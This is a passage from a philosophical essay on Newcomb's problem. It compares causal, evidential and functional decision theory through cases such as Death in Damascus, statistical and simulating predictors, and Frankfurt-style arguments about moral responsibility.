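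However, the predictor examined an earlier state of the agent, or a model of her, and not the person now looking at the boxes. Soares acknowledges this in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* and says he doesn't think he personally can control the past. The box is full because the algorithm takes one box, and he is a person wrapped around that algorithm, but the predictor looked at a different instance of it. He compares this to two people who use different calculators to investigate the number 1331, one of whom has already bet on the result. It would be strange to credit that bet to the calculator the other person used later. So even a leading defender of FDT grants part of the claim that the agent is only read, since he says the algorithm determines the contents of the box but is reluctant to say the person does.

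In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) tries to reconcile genuine choice with a mechanical and even deterministic universe. He distinguishes an outcome that nobody can alter from one that would come about whatever the agent did, and argues that only the second makes choosing futile. A driver sees a child in the road and brakes. If the universe is deterministic, it was already settled that the driver would brake and the child would live. Braking still wasn't futile, because the child would have died if the driver hadn't braked.

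Compatibilism answers people who think there is no decision to make, but it doesn't settle which decision is right. A causal theorist can be a compatibilist and say that she freely chooses to take both boxes. She can also accept Drescher's distinction and say that leaving the $1,000 is futile in his sense, because the opaque box would have held the same amount either way.

Compatibilists also argue that an agent told on good authority that she was about to take one box could take both to prove the authority wrong. The predictor therefore has to hide its forecast, at least from agents who would defy it. They infer that the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure and doesn't determine it.

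The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the agent could have done otherwise in the actual game, where she hears no forecast. Hearing one would give her decision function a new input. The function may return "both boxes" when given the forecast "you will take one box" and "one box" when given no forecast, and both outputs can be fully determined.

*Decisions are not about changing the world* defends the opposing view that people are automatons, possibly with some randomness, and that deciding is only a way of learning which possible world one lives in. On this view, the agent learns that she is a one-boxer much as she might learn her blood type. But her blood type would be the same if she never took the test, whereas if she never thought about the boxes, there would be no conclusion to discover and no choice for an accurate predictor to have foreseen. Deciding may well be a way of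 learning what she will do, but it also brings about her action.

### Are FDT agents more deluded than CDT agents?

Someone could accept that a predicted agent chooses her act and still deny that she chooses the output of a mathematical function, let alone what a predictor did yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares expect critics to call FDT agents deluded about what they control, and they reply that an FDT agent is no more deluded than a CDT agent.

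A CDT agent with a deterministic brain who is about to take both boxes compares what would happen if she took one box with what would happen if she took both, although her brain state permits only one of these acts. An FDT agent likewise compares what would happen under two different outputs of her decision function, although the function has only one output. In philosophers' terms, a token is a particular act at a particular time and place, and a type is a pattern that many tokens can share. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that any principled reason to deny that an FDT agent controls her decision type is also a reason to deny that a deterministic CDT agent controls her decision token. If so, puzzles about control give no reason to prefer either theory.

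A causal theorist can answer that her own supposition makes physical sense. A surgeon with an electrode could make the agent's hand reach for both boxes without altering anything that had already happened. Pearl's do-operator represents interventions of this kind, and experimenters carry them out to test causal claims. Nobody can intervene on a function in this way. An electrode can make a calculator display the wrong sum, but it can't change the sum. CDT therefore asks the agent to suppose something false but possible, whereas FDT needs logical counterfactuals.

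In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is an ordinary fact that could have been otherwise. A causal theorist would still object that she is now evaluating what kind of agent to be, when the question was which boxes to take.

The surgeon isn't a perfect model of choosing either. The electrode moves the agent's hand regardless of what she has concluded, but when she deliberates, she wants to know what would happen if she reached a different conclusion. In a deterministic world, she could have reached a different conclusion only if the past or the laws of nature had been different. The causal theorist has to place that difference after the prediction. The theorist may be right that people ordinarily understand "if I were to take both boxes" this way, but physics alone doesn't determine where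 the difference belongs.

Starting from Newcomb problems, the philosopher Huw Price (2011) argues for a modest subjectivism about causation, on which one can't fully understand objective causation without referring to the point of view of someone who has to act. If he is right, the physical account of causation is less independent of the agent than it looks, and a causal theorist can't settle what the agent controls by finding the causes first. The parity argument does answer the objection that an FDT agent can't choose her output because it is already determined, since that objection would apply to a CDT agent's act as well. But it doesn't make control over a function as well understood as control over a hand.

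### Death in Damascus

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT agents have a delusion of their own, or at least act as if they did. They use a story that Gibbard and Harper made popular among decision theorists. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

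In the decision problem, Death works from an appointment book, in which he has already written the city where he foresaw the agent would be. He is a perfect predictor. The agent values her life at $1,000,000, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. She knows all this. Since she will die in either city, it seems obvious that she should stay in Damascus and save the $1,000.

Let s be her credence that she will stay. Because Death is never wrong, s is also her credence that Death will be in Damascus. In CDT, she holds Death's location fixed while she compares her options:

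> stay: (1 − s) × $1,000,000
>
> flee: s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she is 90% sure she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so she prepares to flee. But once she expects to flee, she also expects to find Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. Gibbard and Harper thought this instability was just part of the man's situation. Any reason he has to expect to go to one city is a reason to think he would live longer in the other.

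In the philosopher James Joyce's account, the agent gradually becomes more confident that she will do whichever looks better, until both options look equally good. This happens when s is 0.5005, at which point she calculates that each option is worth $499,500. Joyce permits her to do either, and Soares and Levinstein assume that she will stay or flee at random, with probabilities that match her credences. She always dies, and almost half the time she also wastes $1,000 on fleeing.

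The calculation treats her present act as the one thing Death has failed to predict. She believes Death will be wherever she is, but each line of the calculation gives her roughly an even chance of escaping him. An FDT agent instead supposes that Death's book would contain a different city if her decision function had a different output. She then dies whichever city she chooses, but she keeps her $1,000 if she stays in Damascus, so she stays.

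A causal theorist will reply that she accepts that Death has predicted her choice and that she will die. But she is asking what each act would cause, and whichever city Death has written down, she would survive in the other. Afterwards she can truthfully say, on her understanding of "would", that she would have lived if she had gone elsewhere.

Ahmed devised a variant that makes this reply hard to accept. Fleeing is now free, and someone offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it, but not how it will land. Buying the coin and letting it pick the city gives her a 50% chance of survival, while she is certain to die without it. CDT values the coin at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $499,999. The values of staying and fleeing add up to $1,000,000, so at least one of them is worth $500,000 or more, and she declines the coin because CDT values it at less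 than that.

Soares and Levinstein accept that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, so they add a case that doesn't depend on how the agent handles her credences. In this version, escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her, and she can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death meets her there, she will speak with the gods after she dies, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
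|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing the mountain pays less than going to either city, so any standard version of CDT rules it out. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so the agent would get nothing in either city and $500 on the mountain. An FDT agent therefore climbs.

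These cases are more damaging to CDT than Newcomb's problem, because nobody can complain that Death rewards irrational people. But EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all of them, so they don't show that an agent should intervene on her decision function. They don't show that one-boxing is right either. Spencer and Wells argue for taking the safe envelope in the Frustrater, which has a similar structure, but still argue for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

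The cases also suggest that a predicted agent still has something to decide. Although Death predicts her perfectly, the advice to stay in Damascus and keep the $1,000 seems good, and she could follow it by thinking about it.

### Can the agent predict herself?

The CDT calculation for Damascus used s, the agent's credence about what she would do. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that she can have such a credence while she deliberates. If they are right, the problem in Damascus arises earlier than Joyce thinks, because the agent has no value of s to use in the calculation.

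One argument on their side is that the price a person would pay for a bet, which philosophers often use to measure her credence, doesn't measure her credence about her own actions. Suppose someone offers an agent a ticket that pays $10 if she raises her left hand in the next minute. She would pay almost $10 for it because she can raise her hand, even if she thought before the offer that she probably wouldn't. Levi also argued that an agent who is certain of choosing rationally, and has worked out that one option is worse, must be certain that she won't take it. She could then no longer regard it as an option, and she needs options in order to deliberate.

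Joyce and Alan Hájek think that deliberating agents can have credences about what they will choose. The betting argument may show only that bets measure these credences poorly. People often have well-founded expectations about what they will do. Someone can study a menu while suspecting that she will order the usual. She knows that her choice will make this expectation true or false, so she needn't treat it as settled while she decides.

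Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, explains the appeal of Spohn and Levi's position without relying on bets. He derives rules like theirs about predicting one's own choices from a general principle against circular reasoning. An agent reasons in a circle if, for example, she uses a forecast of her choice to make that choice. Gaifman considers only the agent's perspective, which lets him set aside the metaphysics of free will. A forecast of her choice may be available to an observer and still be useless to her as a premise in making it.

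If Spohn and Levi are right, the agent in Damascus has no credence about where Death will be, since that would amount to a credence about her own act. Without that credence, CDT gives no advice. In Newcomb's problem, CDT still recommends both boxes, because it does so for every value of p. EDT uses credences conditional on each act. It can do without credences about the acts themselves only if it treats those conditional credences as basic, rather than defining them as ratios of credences.

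FDT fares better because the agent supposes each possible output in turn and doesn't need to assign a credence to any of them. The calculation for transparent boxes did include one such credence, q, but taking one box came out ahead for every value of q.

If Joyce and Hájek are right, the calculation for Damascus stands, and so does CDT's verdict against buying the coin. But their view also undermines the claim that prediction excludes choice. An agent could be 99% sure that she will take one box, go on deliberating, and then take it for the reasons she has found. If her own forecast doesn't stop her from choosing, it is hard to see why someone else's should. Spohn and Levi don't support that claim either, because they restrict only what the agent can predict about herself. On their view, the predictor may know what she will do while the question is still open for her.

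### Are the two camps playing different games?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are answering questions about different games, and that the usual description of the problem doesn't specify which game the agent is playing. Gregory Benford, who collaborated with William Newcomb, reports that Newcomb himself would have taken only the opaque box, asking why anyone would fight a God-like being.

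Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's guess. There are two ways to break down the probability of each combination:

> P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)
>
> P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Wolpert and Benford's first player, Fearful, uses the first line, in which the predictor controls P(g | y), the probability of each guess given her choice, and she controls P(y), the probability of each choice. If the predictor is accurate, she does best by taking one box. Their other player, Realist, uses the second line, in which the predictor controls P(g), the probability of each guess, and she controls P(y | g), the probability of each choice given the guess. She assumes she can make P(y | g) the same for both guesses, so that her choice is independent of the prediction, and she does best by taking both boxes.

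No game can give the players both kinds of control. Suppose the predictor is right 60% of the time about each choice, and the agent takes one box half the time. She then takes one box 60% of the time when the predictor has guessed "one box" but only 40% of the time when it has guessed "both", so her choice isn't independent of the guess. The same holds for any accuracy above one half, unless she is certain to take one box or certain to take both. This is why Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's accuracy a red herring.

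Their result makes the worry about better-than-chance prediction precise. If an agent's choice is uncertain and a predictor is right more than half the time about each option, the choice can't be statistically independent of the prediction. If freedom requires this independence, an agent facing even a mediocre predictor isn't free. Compatibilists will deny that freedom requires it.

Wolpert and Benford make the contrast clearer by reversing the order of events. Their equations don't depend on time, so the predictor could make its "prediction" after the choice, or even watch the agent choose. Fearful would then worry that the predictor could see her, while Realist would have to believe she could hide her choice so well that the predictor could only guess.

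But few causal decision theorists hold Realist's view. They usually accept that the choice and the prediction are correlated, and deny only that the choice influences the prediction. Wolpert and Benford count it as a merit that their analysis doesn't need causation, but without causation they can't describe the case the two camps disagree about, in which the choice is correlated with the prediction but has no effect on it. Fearful's game doesn't match the original problem either. Wolpert and Benford note that in conventional game theory it would need two stages, with the agent moving first, whereas in Newcomb's problem the predictor moves first.

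Accuracy also matters more than the phrase "red herring" suggests. If the predictor is better than chance but below the 50.05% threshold, the two games are still incompatible, but Fearful should take both boxes too. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, proving that the better choice depends on what the player believes about the additional data the predictor has collected. She should take one box if she thinks those data make the predictor almost omniscient, and both if she doesn't expect them to reduce its uncertainty about her decision enough.

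## Does it matter how the predictor reads the agent?

The predictor's method matters a great deal to functional decision theory, and under some conditions it matters to causal decision theory too. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's accuracy but not its method. Two equally accurate methods could connect the forecast to the agent's choice in different ways.

### Four ways of reading

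| How the predictor reads her | What the forecast depends on | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | How similar people have chosen | Both | One box, if she can't tell what the predictor expects of people like her | Both, unless enough of those people reason as she does |
| Scan of brain or character | Traits that will help to shape her choice | Both | One box, unless she already knows the relevant traits | One box only if the scan captures how she will reason |
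| Reasoning about source code | What her program returns | Both | One box | One box |
| Full simulation | What a running copy of her does | Both if she is sure she isn't the copy, otherwise perhaps one | One box | One box |

A scan is the hardest of these to classify. Measuring the size of someone's brain only puts her in another statistical group, while a scan that shows how she weighs arguments is close to a simulation. A scan might also pick up her first inclination. Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, argues that if she is aware of this inclination, her final choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so under EDT she can take both boxes. This is a version of the tickle defence.

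A predictor with the source code can sometimes prove what a program will return without running it. FDT treats such a proof the same as a simulation, because in both cases the prediction depends subjunctively on the agent's decision function. CDT may treat the two differently, because a running copy of a person might itself be a person.

### A predictor that someone could build today

Neal, a statistician, describes a predictor that needs only existing technology. It sorts people by ordinary yes-or-no facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall, or have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four such facts give 16 groups. Groups of people differ in almost everything they do, so it would be a strange coincidence if all 16 took one box equally often.

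The predictor has to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, and this takes some care. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor simply forecasts the more common choice in each group, it is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. It can even these out by adding chance. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group, and is then right about 77% of both kinds of player. Neal works through other cases in the same way:

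| Share of the population in each group | Share of each group taking one box | Highest accuracy for both kinds of player |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 5%, 55% | 77.0% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 80%, 10%, 70% | 70.7% |
| 10%, 90% | 40%, 0% | 94.1% |

He chose these proportions to illustrate the method and didn't measure them, so the accuracies show what a predictor could achieve if people divided up this way.

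To get real figures, the predictor would have to watch people choose, since they may act differently with real money than they say they would in an imaginary game. Neal's predictor therefore lies to its first players. It tells them that its accuracy is, say, 80%, perhaps bribing others to pose as satisfied past players, and records what they do. If the results don't support that accuracy, it starts again with new players and a lower figure. Once the accuracy it claims matches the accuracy it can achieve, it can run the game honestly. Possibly no figure above the 50.05% threshold would match, but Neal thinks this is unlikely.

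There is a little experimental evidence. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a series of prisoner's dilemmas, then a version of Newcomb's problem. They told the participants that a program developed at MIT had analyzed their earlier answers, and that 92% of people who took one box had found the large prize in it, against 17% of those who took both. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule and tested it on the same 40 people. The prize was also worth only about a dollar.

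Good overall accuracy isn't enough to create a Newcomb problem, because each player also needs reason to think that accuracy applies to her. Neal points out that the philosophy student in Viger, Hoefer and Viger's scene has no such reason. She knows the predictor asked only about her studies, and she knows what her classmates think of one-boxers, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Under EDT, she should therefore take both boxes.

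The same happens whenever a player knows her group and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it. The predictor can prevent this by keeping its method secret or by using traits that people can't observe in themselves, such as gene variants. If a player knows nothing that distinguishes her group from the others, the overall accuracy applies to her exactly. If she knows a little more, it applies approximately. Suppose the accuracy is 70% and she knows she belongs to a group containing 80% of the population, but not whether that group leans toward one-boxing or two-boxing. On Neal's assumptions about her prior beliefs, she should think the forecast is about 72% likely to be correct. For someone in the other 20%, the figure is about 63%. Both are well above the threshold, so EDT still recommends one box.

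A real player would know much more about herself than this. She might have had an unusual religious upbringing, or she might think of a new argument while looking at the boxes, and conclude that statistics about other people don't apply to her. Neal concedes that only a trial could show whether the predictor can still predict her choice. For his argument, he needs a case that readers can picture without imagining anything supernatural.

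### Why Neal would take both boxes

Neal begins with a version of the smoking lesion problem that the tickle defence can't resolve. Everyone in it wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. The lesion makes people more likely to use a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. No craving reveals the lesion in advance, so deciding to smoke is evidence of having it, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks smoking is still right, because abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion.

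He then describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves every opaque box empty if most would take both. A player knows that 80% of people choose the same way but not which way, and she begins by thinking the two possibilities equally likely. If she regards herself as typical, then taking one box is evidence that most people do, and her credence that her box is full becomes

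> (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. Yet within any one population, all the opaque boxes hold the same amount, so everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000 more than anyone who takes one.

Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. A predictor there is 80% accurate, and may have church membership lists, library records, restaurant orders or everyone's bowling scores. Neal thinks a player who knew exactly how her choice came to be linked with the forecast would see that she should take both boxes, just as she would smoke if she knew all about the lesion. This is true of every possible explanation of the link, so she should also take both when she doesn't know which one is right. He suspects that one-boxers find this hard to see because there are so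 many possible explanations. Shafir and Tversky call the resulting mistake quasi-magical thinking, in which people who are uncertain about something already settled act as if they could still influence it.

Ahmed rejects the inference from what a player should do when she knows how the forecast was made to what she should do when she doesn't. Her choice is evidence about what is in the box only until she learns how the forecast was made. An evidentialist can therefore take one box before learning this and both boxes afterwards. Neal finds this pattern irrational, but a committed evidentialist already accepts it. Neal's examples should be more persuasive to people who take one box because they imagine a mysterious being whose forecasts nobody can explain.

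They also do little to undermine FDT. An FDT agent already smokes in the lesion case, and she can agree with Neal about the town if the predictor only looked at bowling scores, but doing so may weaken the original argument for one-boxing.

### Prediction by nationality

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) raises the problem of predictors that don't represent how the agent decides. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only which country the agent comes from. Or perhaps the predictor has painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will find the box hard to leave behind. Because neither predictor represents how she decides, the forecasts don't seem to be subjunctively dependent on her decision, and FDT should imply that she ought to take both boxes.

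MacAskill thinks most realistic ways of predicting a choice are like this. If so, FDT recommends two boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to show its advantage over CDT. A functional decision theorist could accept this, but MacAskill replies that the intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on whether the predictor ran a simulation. Shafir and Tversky's result gives him some support, since most of their participants took one box against a program that had supposedly only looked for patterns in their answers.

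Several readers who replied to MacAskill were happy to take both boxes. They said the agent's decision doesn't affect where she comes from, so she should take the extra $1,000. One added that EDT would agree if the predictor always filled the box for Scots and never for the English. An Englishman who knows this also knows that his box is empty, whatever he does. EDT and CDT can disagree about the nationality case only if the agent is unsure how her compatriots tend to choose, as in Neal's scenarios.

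Abram Demski, who works on decision theories of this kind, suggested in his reply to MacAskill that there are two classes of Newcomb problem. In some, the forecast is only evidentially linked to the agent's choice, and it isn't clear that she should want to take one box. In others, the forecast depends on her decision function. He also thought that a forecast based on nationality might not be a pure case of the evidential kind. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of the reason a Scottish agent takes both boxes. If her reasoning had led to one box, the reasoning of the others who read the tale might have too. That would slightly change how Scots behave as a group, though perhaps not by enough to change the forecast.

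An agent who takes one box gives up $1,000, and a full box is worth $1,000,000, so FDT recommends one box if that output raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. If there is even a 1% chance that the readers of the fairy tale would change the forecast, she should leave the $1,000. MacAskill may therefore be wrong that FDT takes both boxes against most realistic predictors. But this doesn't help FDT much, because his other objection still applies. He calls the theory a "promissory note" until someone can say what would have changed along with her decision.

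### When a small change in the mechanism changes the advice

MacAskill argues that no sharp line separates a statistical regularity from a prediction, although FDT treats them very differently. Suppose a bodily condition makes people take one box and also, through a chain of physical causes, puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the last link in the chain is a person who checks for the condition and puts the money in if she finds it. She is making a prediction, so MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking one box. He finds it arbitrary that adding a person makes such a difference. One can also imagine a long series of mechanisms, each slightly more like a predictor than the one before. FDT's advice has to switch somewhere in the series, between two mechanisms that hardly differ.

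A commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* denied that adding the person changes anything. The agent's decision doesn't determine whether she has the condition, even when the person looks for it, so FDT recommends taking both boxes with or without the person.

That answer doesn't deal with the gradual series. Demski and others pointed out that any theory that picks the best option will sometimes switch abruptly. A traveller who wants the cheaper of two hotels changes her mind when the price of one rises by a penny, though the two are then almost equally good and it hardly matters which she picks. But if subjunctive dependence were all or nothing, a tiny physical change could turn one-boxing from a loss of $1,000 into a gain of nearly $1 million.

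The comparison with hotels therefore works only if dependence comes in degrees. In that case, the two choices would be equally good when one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 0.1 percentage points, so the advice would switch at that point. Yudkowsky and Soares think a less accurate representation gives a weaker dependence, which suggests that dependence does come in degrees, but they don't explain how to measure it.

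### Which function is the predictor computing?

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same answers as ours if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill sees only two physical processes, which people can interpret in various ways. If he is right, whether a simulation ran the agent's decision function depends on how someone interprets its outputs, and so does FDT's advice.

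A difference in notation isn't a serious problem by itself. One commenter imagined an agent who outputs "one box" and a simulation that outputs "une boîte". Neither the difference in language nor a difference in speed or power consumption affects whether the predictor fills the box. The foreign calculator would also display something different if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, whichever way one reads the minus sign. FDT needs both machines to depend on the sum, and they do, even if nobody can say which of two functions the foreign one "really" computes.

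MacAskill's broader worry is harder to answer. On most accounts, a physical system computes a function if one can match its states to the steps of the computation. With enough freedom in the matching, a single system computes many functions. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and under FDT she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. Demski agreed that a good account must rule this out, and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

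He added that people who reject FDT may need such an account too. Anyone who thinks a mind is a computation has to say which physical systems perform it, if only to know which of them can suffer. Neal defends causal decision theory, but his treatment of very accurate predictors relies on this view of the mind.

### Why near-perfect prediction may need a simulation

More facts about each player should improve statistical prediction, but Neal doubts that it could ever reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99%. A player's choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces or her pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would need very fine detail about her brain, perhaps down to the strength of individual connections between nerve cells. No earlier player will have had a brain quite like hers, so data on past players can't show how those details would affect her choice.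 Neal concludes that the predictor must simulate her thoughts and her surroundings.

Nobody can simulate a person now, and a perfect simulation may be impossible, because quantum physics doesn't allow anyone to copy the complete state of an unknown system without disturbing it. A less detailed copy might be enough if thought depends only on larger features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that a simulation could produce a conscious person very like the player, but that this person would sometimes choose differently. The simulation would also have to finish before the real player began to deliberate. The predictor could use a very fast computer, or in principle slow the player down by keeping her in a strong gravitational field.

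Neal's argument is strongest for people who keep changing their minds. A predictor doesn't need a simulation to foresee the choice of a philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years. If most players were that settled, a predictor using only statistics might reach the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares use. Neal's argument applies better to a predictor that is almost never wrong about anyone, including people who have never heard of the problem.

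### The agent may be the simulation

According to functionalism, a system has a mind if it is organized in the right way, whatever it is made of. If functionalism is true, a detailed enough simulation of the player is conscious, and its experience of standing in front of two boxes is just like hers. A player who knows that the predictor runs such a simulation therefore can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation.

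This changes the advice of CDT, because a simulated player does influence what goes into the box. Suppose that she cares about the real participant's money whichever of the two she is. Compare taking one box with taking both:

- If she is the real participant, the contents of the opaque box are already settled, and taking one box costs $1,000.
- If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000, whatever the real participant later does.

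Taking both boxes no longer comes out ahead in every state of the world, so a causal decision theorist has to weigh the possibilities. If she gives each an even chance, the advantage of one-boxing is

> 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT recommends one box without using logical counterfactuals or treating correlation as a reason to act, and its calculation doesn't include the predictor's accuracy. EDT also recommends one box. Neal calculates the advantage under EDT as $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy, which is about twice the advantage under CDT when the accuracy is close to 100%. He explains the difference by the fact that two people face the decision, and each contributes $499,500 if both take one box.

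The argument doesn't require even odds. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation. One-boxing is better if s × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × $1,000, which holds when s is above about 0.1%. A player who is 99% sure that she isn't the simulation should therefore still take one box.

But the player does need some doubt about whether she is real or simulated, and Newcomb's problem seems to exclude it. Under the rules, the predictor has finished before she chooses, and she is supposed to know this. A simulated player who believed it would be wrong. Neal accepts that one could reject the scenario on these grounds, and says that a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction would then be impossible. Either way, he thinks CDT never gives bad advice in a genuine case. A one-boxer may feel that this avoids the original question of what to do when it is certain that the boxes are already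 full or empty.

Another way to remove the doubt is to suppose that the simulation isn't conscious. The player is conscious, so she knows that she is real and takes both boxes. Neal agrees that prediction by an unconscious simulation should count as prediction by statistics. But if the simulation follows her reasoning accurately, it also concludes "I am conscious, so I am real" and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. A causal theorist can accept that result, as she does in the ordinary problem.

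The assumption about what she cares about is easier to reject. Someone might want money only for herself, and reason that if she is the simulation, she will cease to exist after choosing and nothing she does can benefit her. She should then decide as if she were real, and CDT tells her to take both boxes. Neal finds it bizarre not to care about the real participant, who has almost exactly her thoughts and may well be her. He also argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so anyone who cares only about her present self has no reason to care about her own future.

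A commenter on MacAskill's essay took this kind of selfishness more seriously. Discussing MacAskill's case where the agent can see a bomb in one of the boxes, the commenter suggested that people plausibly do care specially about whichever person they are. UDT can't represent this, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another reader replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself before she knew which of the two she was. But if she hasn't done so, she still has a selfish reason to take both boxes.

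The selfishness has to be almost complete, however. At even odds, CDT recommends one box if a simulated player values the real participant's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent of her own. Neal adds that randomizing may be the best choice if the predictor combines the results of several unreliable simulations.

On these assumptions, CDT and FDT agree more often than their reputations suggest. Both recommend taking two boxes against a predictor who only looks up nationalities, and one box against a predictor who runs a conscious copy of the agent. They still disagree about a predictor who reads the agent without running her. Suppose the agent is a short computer program, and a programmer reads its code and proves that it will return "one box". The programmer doesn't simulate the agent, so the program has no reason to suspect that it is a simulation. Neal sets artificial agents aside because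 the standard problem is about people, but on his reasoning a CDT program that knew how the programmer had made the forecast would take both boxes. An FDT program would take only one.

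## Is the agent responsible for the output that was read?

On most accounts of responsibility, an agent who takes one box is responsible for taking it, even if a predictor had predicted that she would. It is less clear whether she controls what the predictor expected, or whether she deserves credit or blame for what is in the opaque box. These questions can have different answers. For example, a student can write her own exam answer without controlling the mark, and she can deserve a good mark that a careless examiner doesn't give her.

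### Whose act is it?

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a widely discussed test of whether an act is someone's own. They hold that a responsible agent has "guidance control", meaning that her act comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is whatever process actually leads to the act, such as deliberation, habit or compulsion. To be responsive, it must register reasons in a fairly regular way and be able to lead her to act differently when she has enough reason to.

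We apply the test to a one-boxer by keeping her way of deciding fixed and changing the facts. An agent who follows EDT or FDT would take both boxes if the transparent box held $2,000,000, or if the predictor did no better than a coin toss, so her deliberation responds to reasons. A two-boxer also passes, since she would leave the transparent box behind if someone charged $2,000 for taking it. Someone hypnotized to take only the opaque box, whatever the amounts, fails because of how she comes to act, not because she is very easy to predict.

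The mechanism must also be the agent's own. In Fischer's *The Free Will Revolution*, a person makes a mechanism her own by acquiring certain beliefs about herself as an agent. An ordinary one-boxer seems to meet this condition if she regards her deliberation as hers and herself as the one who acts on it.

Fischer and Ravizza devised their test for people and their acts, whereas FDT is about the output of a function that several systems can compute. If the predictor ran a copy of the agent's reasoning, that reasoning had already produced "one box" in the predictor's machine before she chose. It seems natural to treat the two runs as separate events and to count only the later one as her act. On that view, she is still the author of her choice even though the predictor anticipated it.

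### A predictor who only reads

Someone might object that the agent isn't responsible because, given an accurate prediction, she couldn't have done otherwise. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacks the principle behind this objection with an example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but prefers not to interfere. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will force him to do it, for example by threat or hypnosis, only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

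Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because his lack of alternatives played no part in why he acted. (Frankfurt later learned that Nozick had used a similar example in lectures some years earlier.)

Newcomb's predictor threatens an agent's responsibility less than Black does in Frankfurt's example. Both predict a decision, and Frankfurt suggests that Black might do so by watching for a twitch that has always come before one choice and never before the other. But Black is also ready to change what Jones does, while the predictor only fills a box or leaves it empty. So if Jones is no less responsible because of Black's presence, the agent is no less responsible for having been examined by the predictor.

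Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's argument. Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, calls it a bad one, but her reasons also support holding the predicted agent responsible. She imagines that Black can foresee each morning how a fair coin will land that evening. If he foresees tails, he tampers with the coin so that it lands heads. Today he foresees heads, so he does nothing. Vihvelin argues that the coin could still have landed tails, and that a person who bet on tails has lost fairly. Similarly, she thinks that Jones can still choose otherwise if Black predicts his choice and doesn't interfere. Frankfurt holds that Jones is responsible although he had no alternative, while Vihvelin holds that he had one, but neither thinks that the forecast makes him less responsible.

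Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that people who believe determinism rules out responsibility can still agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require control. If they are right about determinism, an agent with a deterministic brain isn't responsible for taking one box, whether or not anyone predicted it.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger point out that the problem resembles an old theological debate about whether people can act freely if God knows what they will do. One traditional answer is that knowing about an act doesn't cause it. Newcomb's predictor also infers the choice from earlier facts, whereas *Decision and foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge caused by the future events themselves. If the predictor had foreknowledge in this sense, the agent's act would cause the prediction, and a causal theorist would have a reason to take one box.

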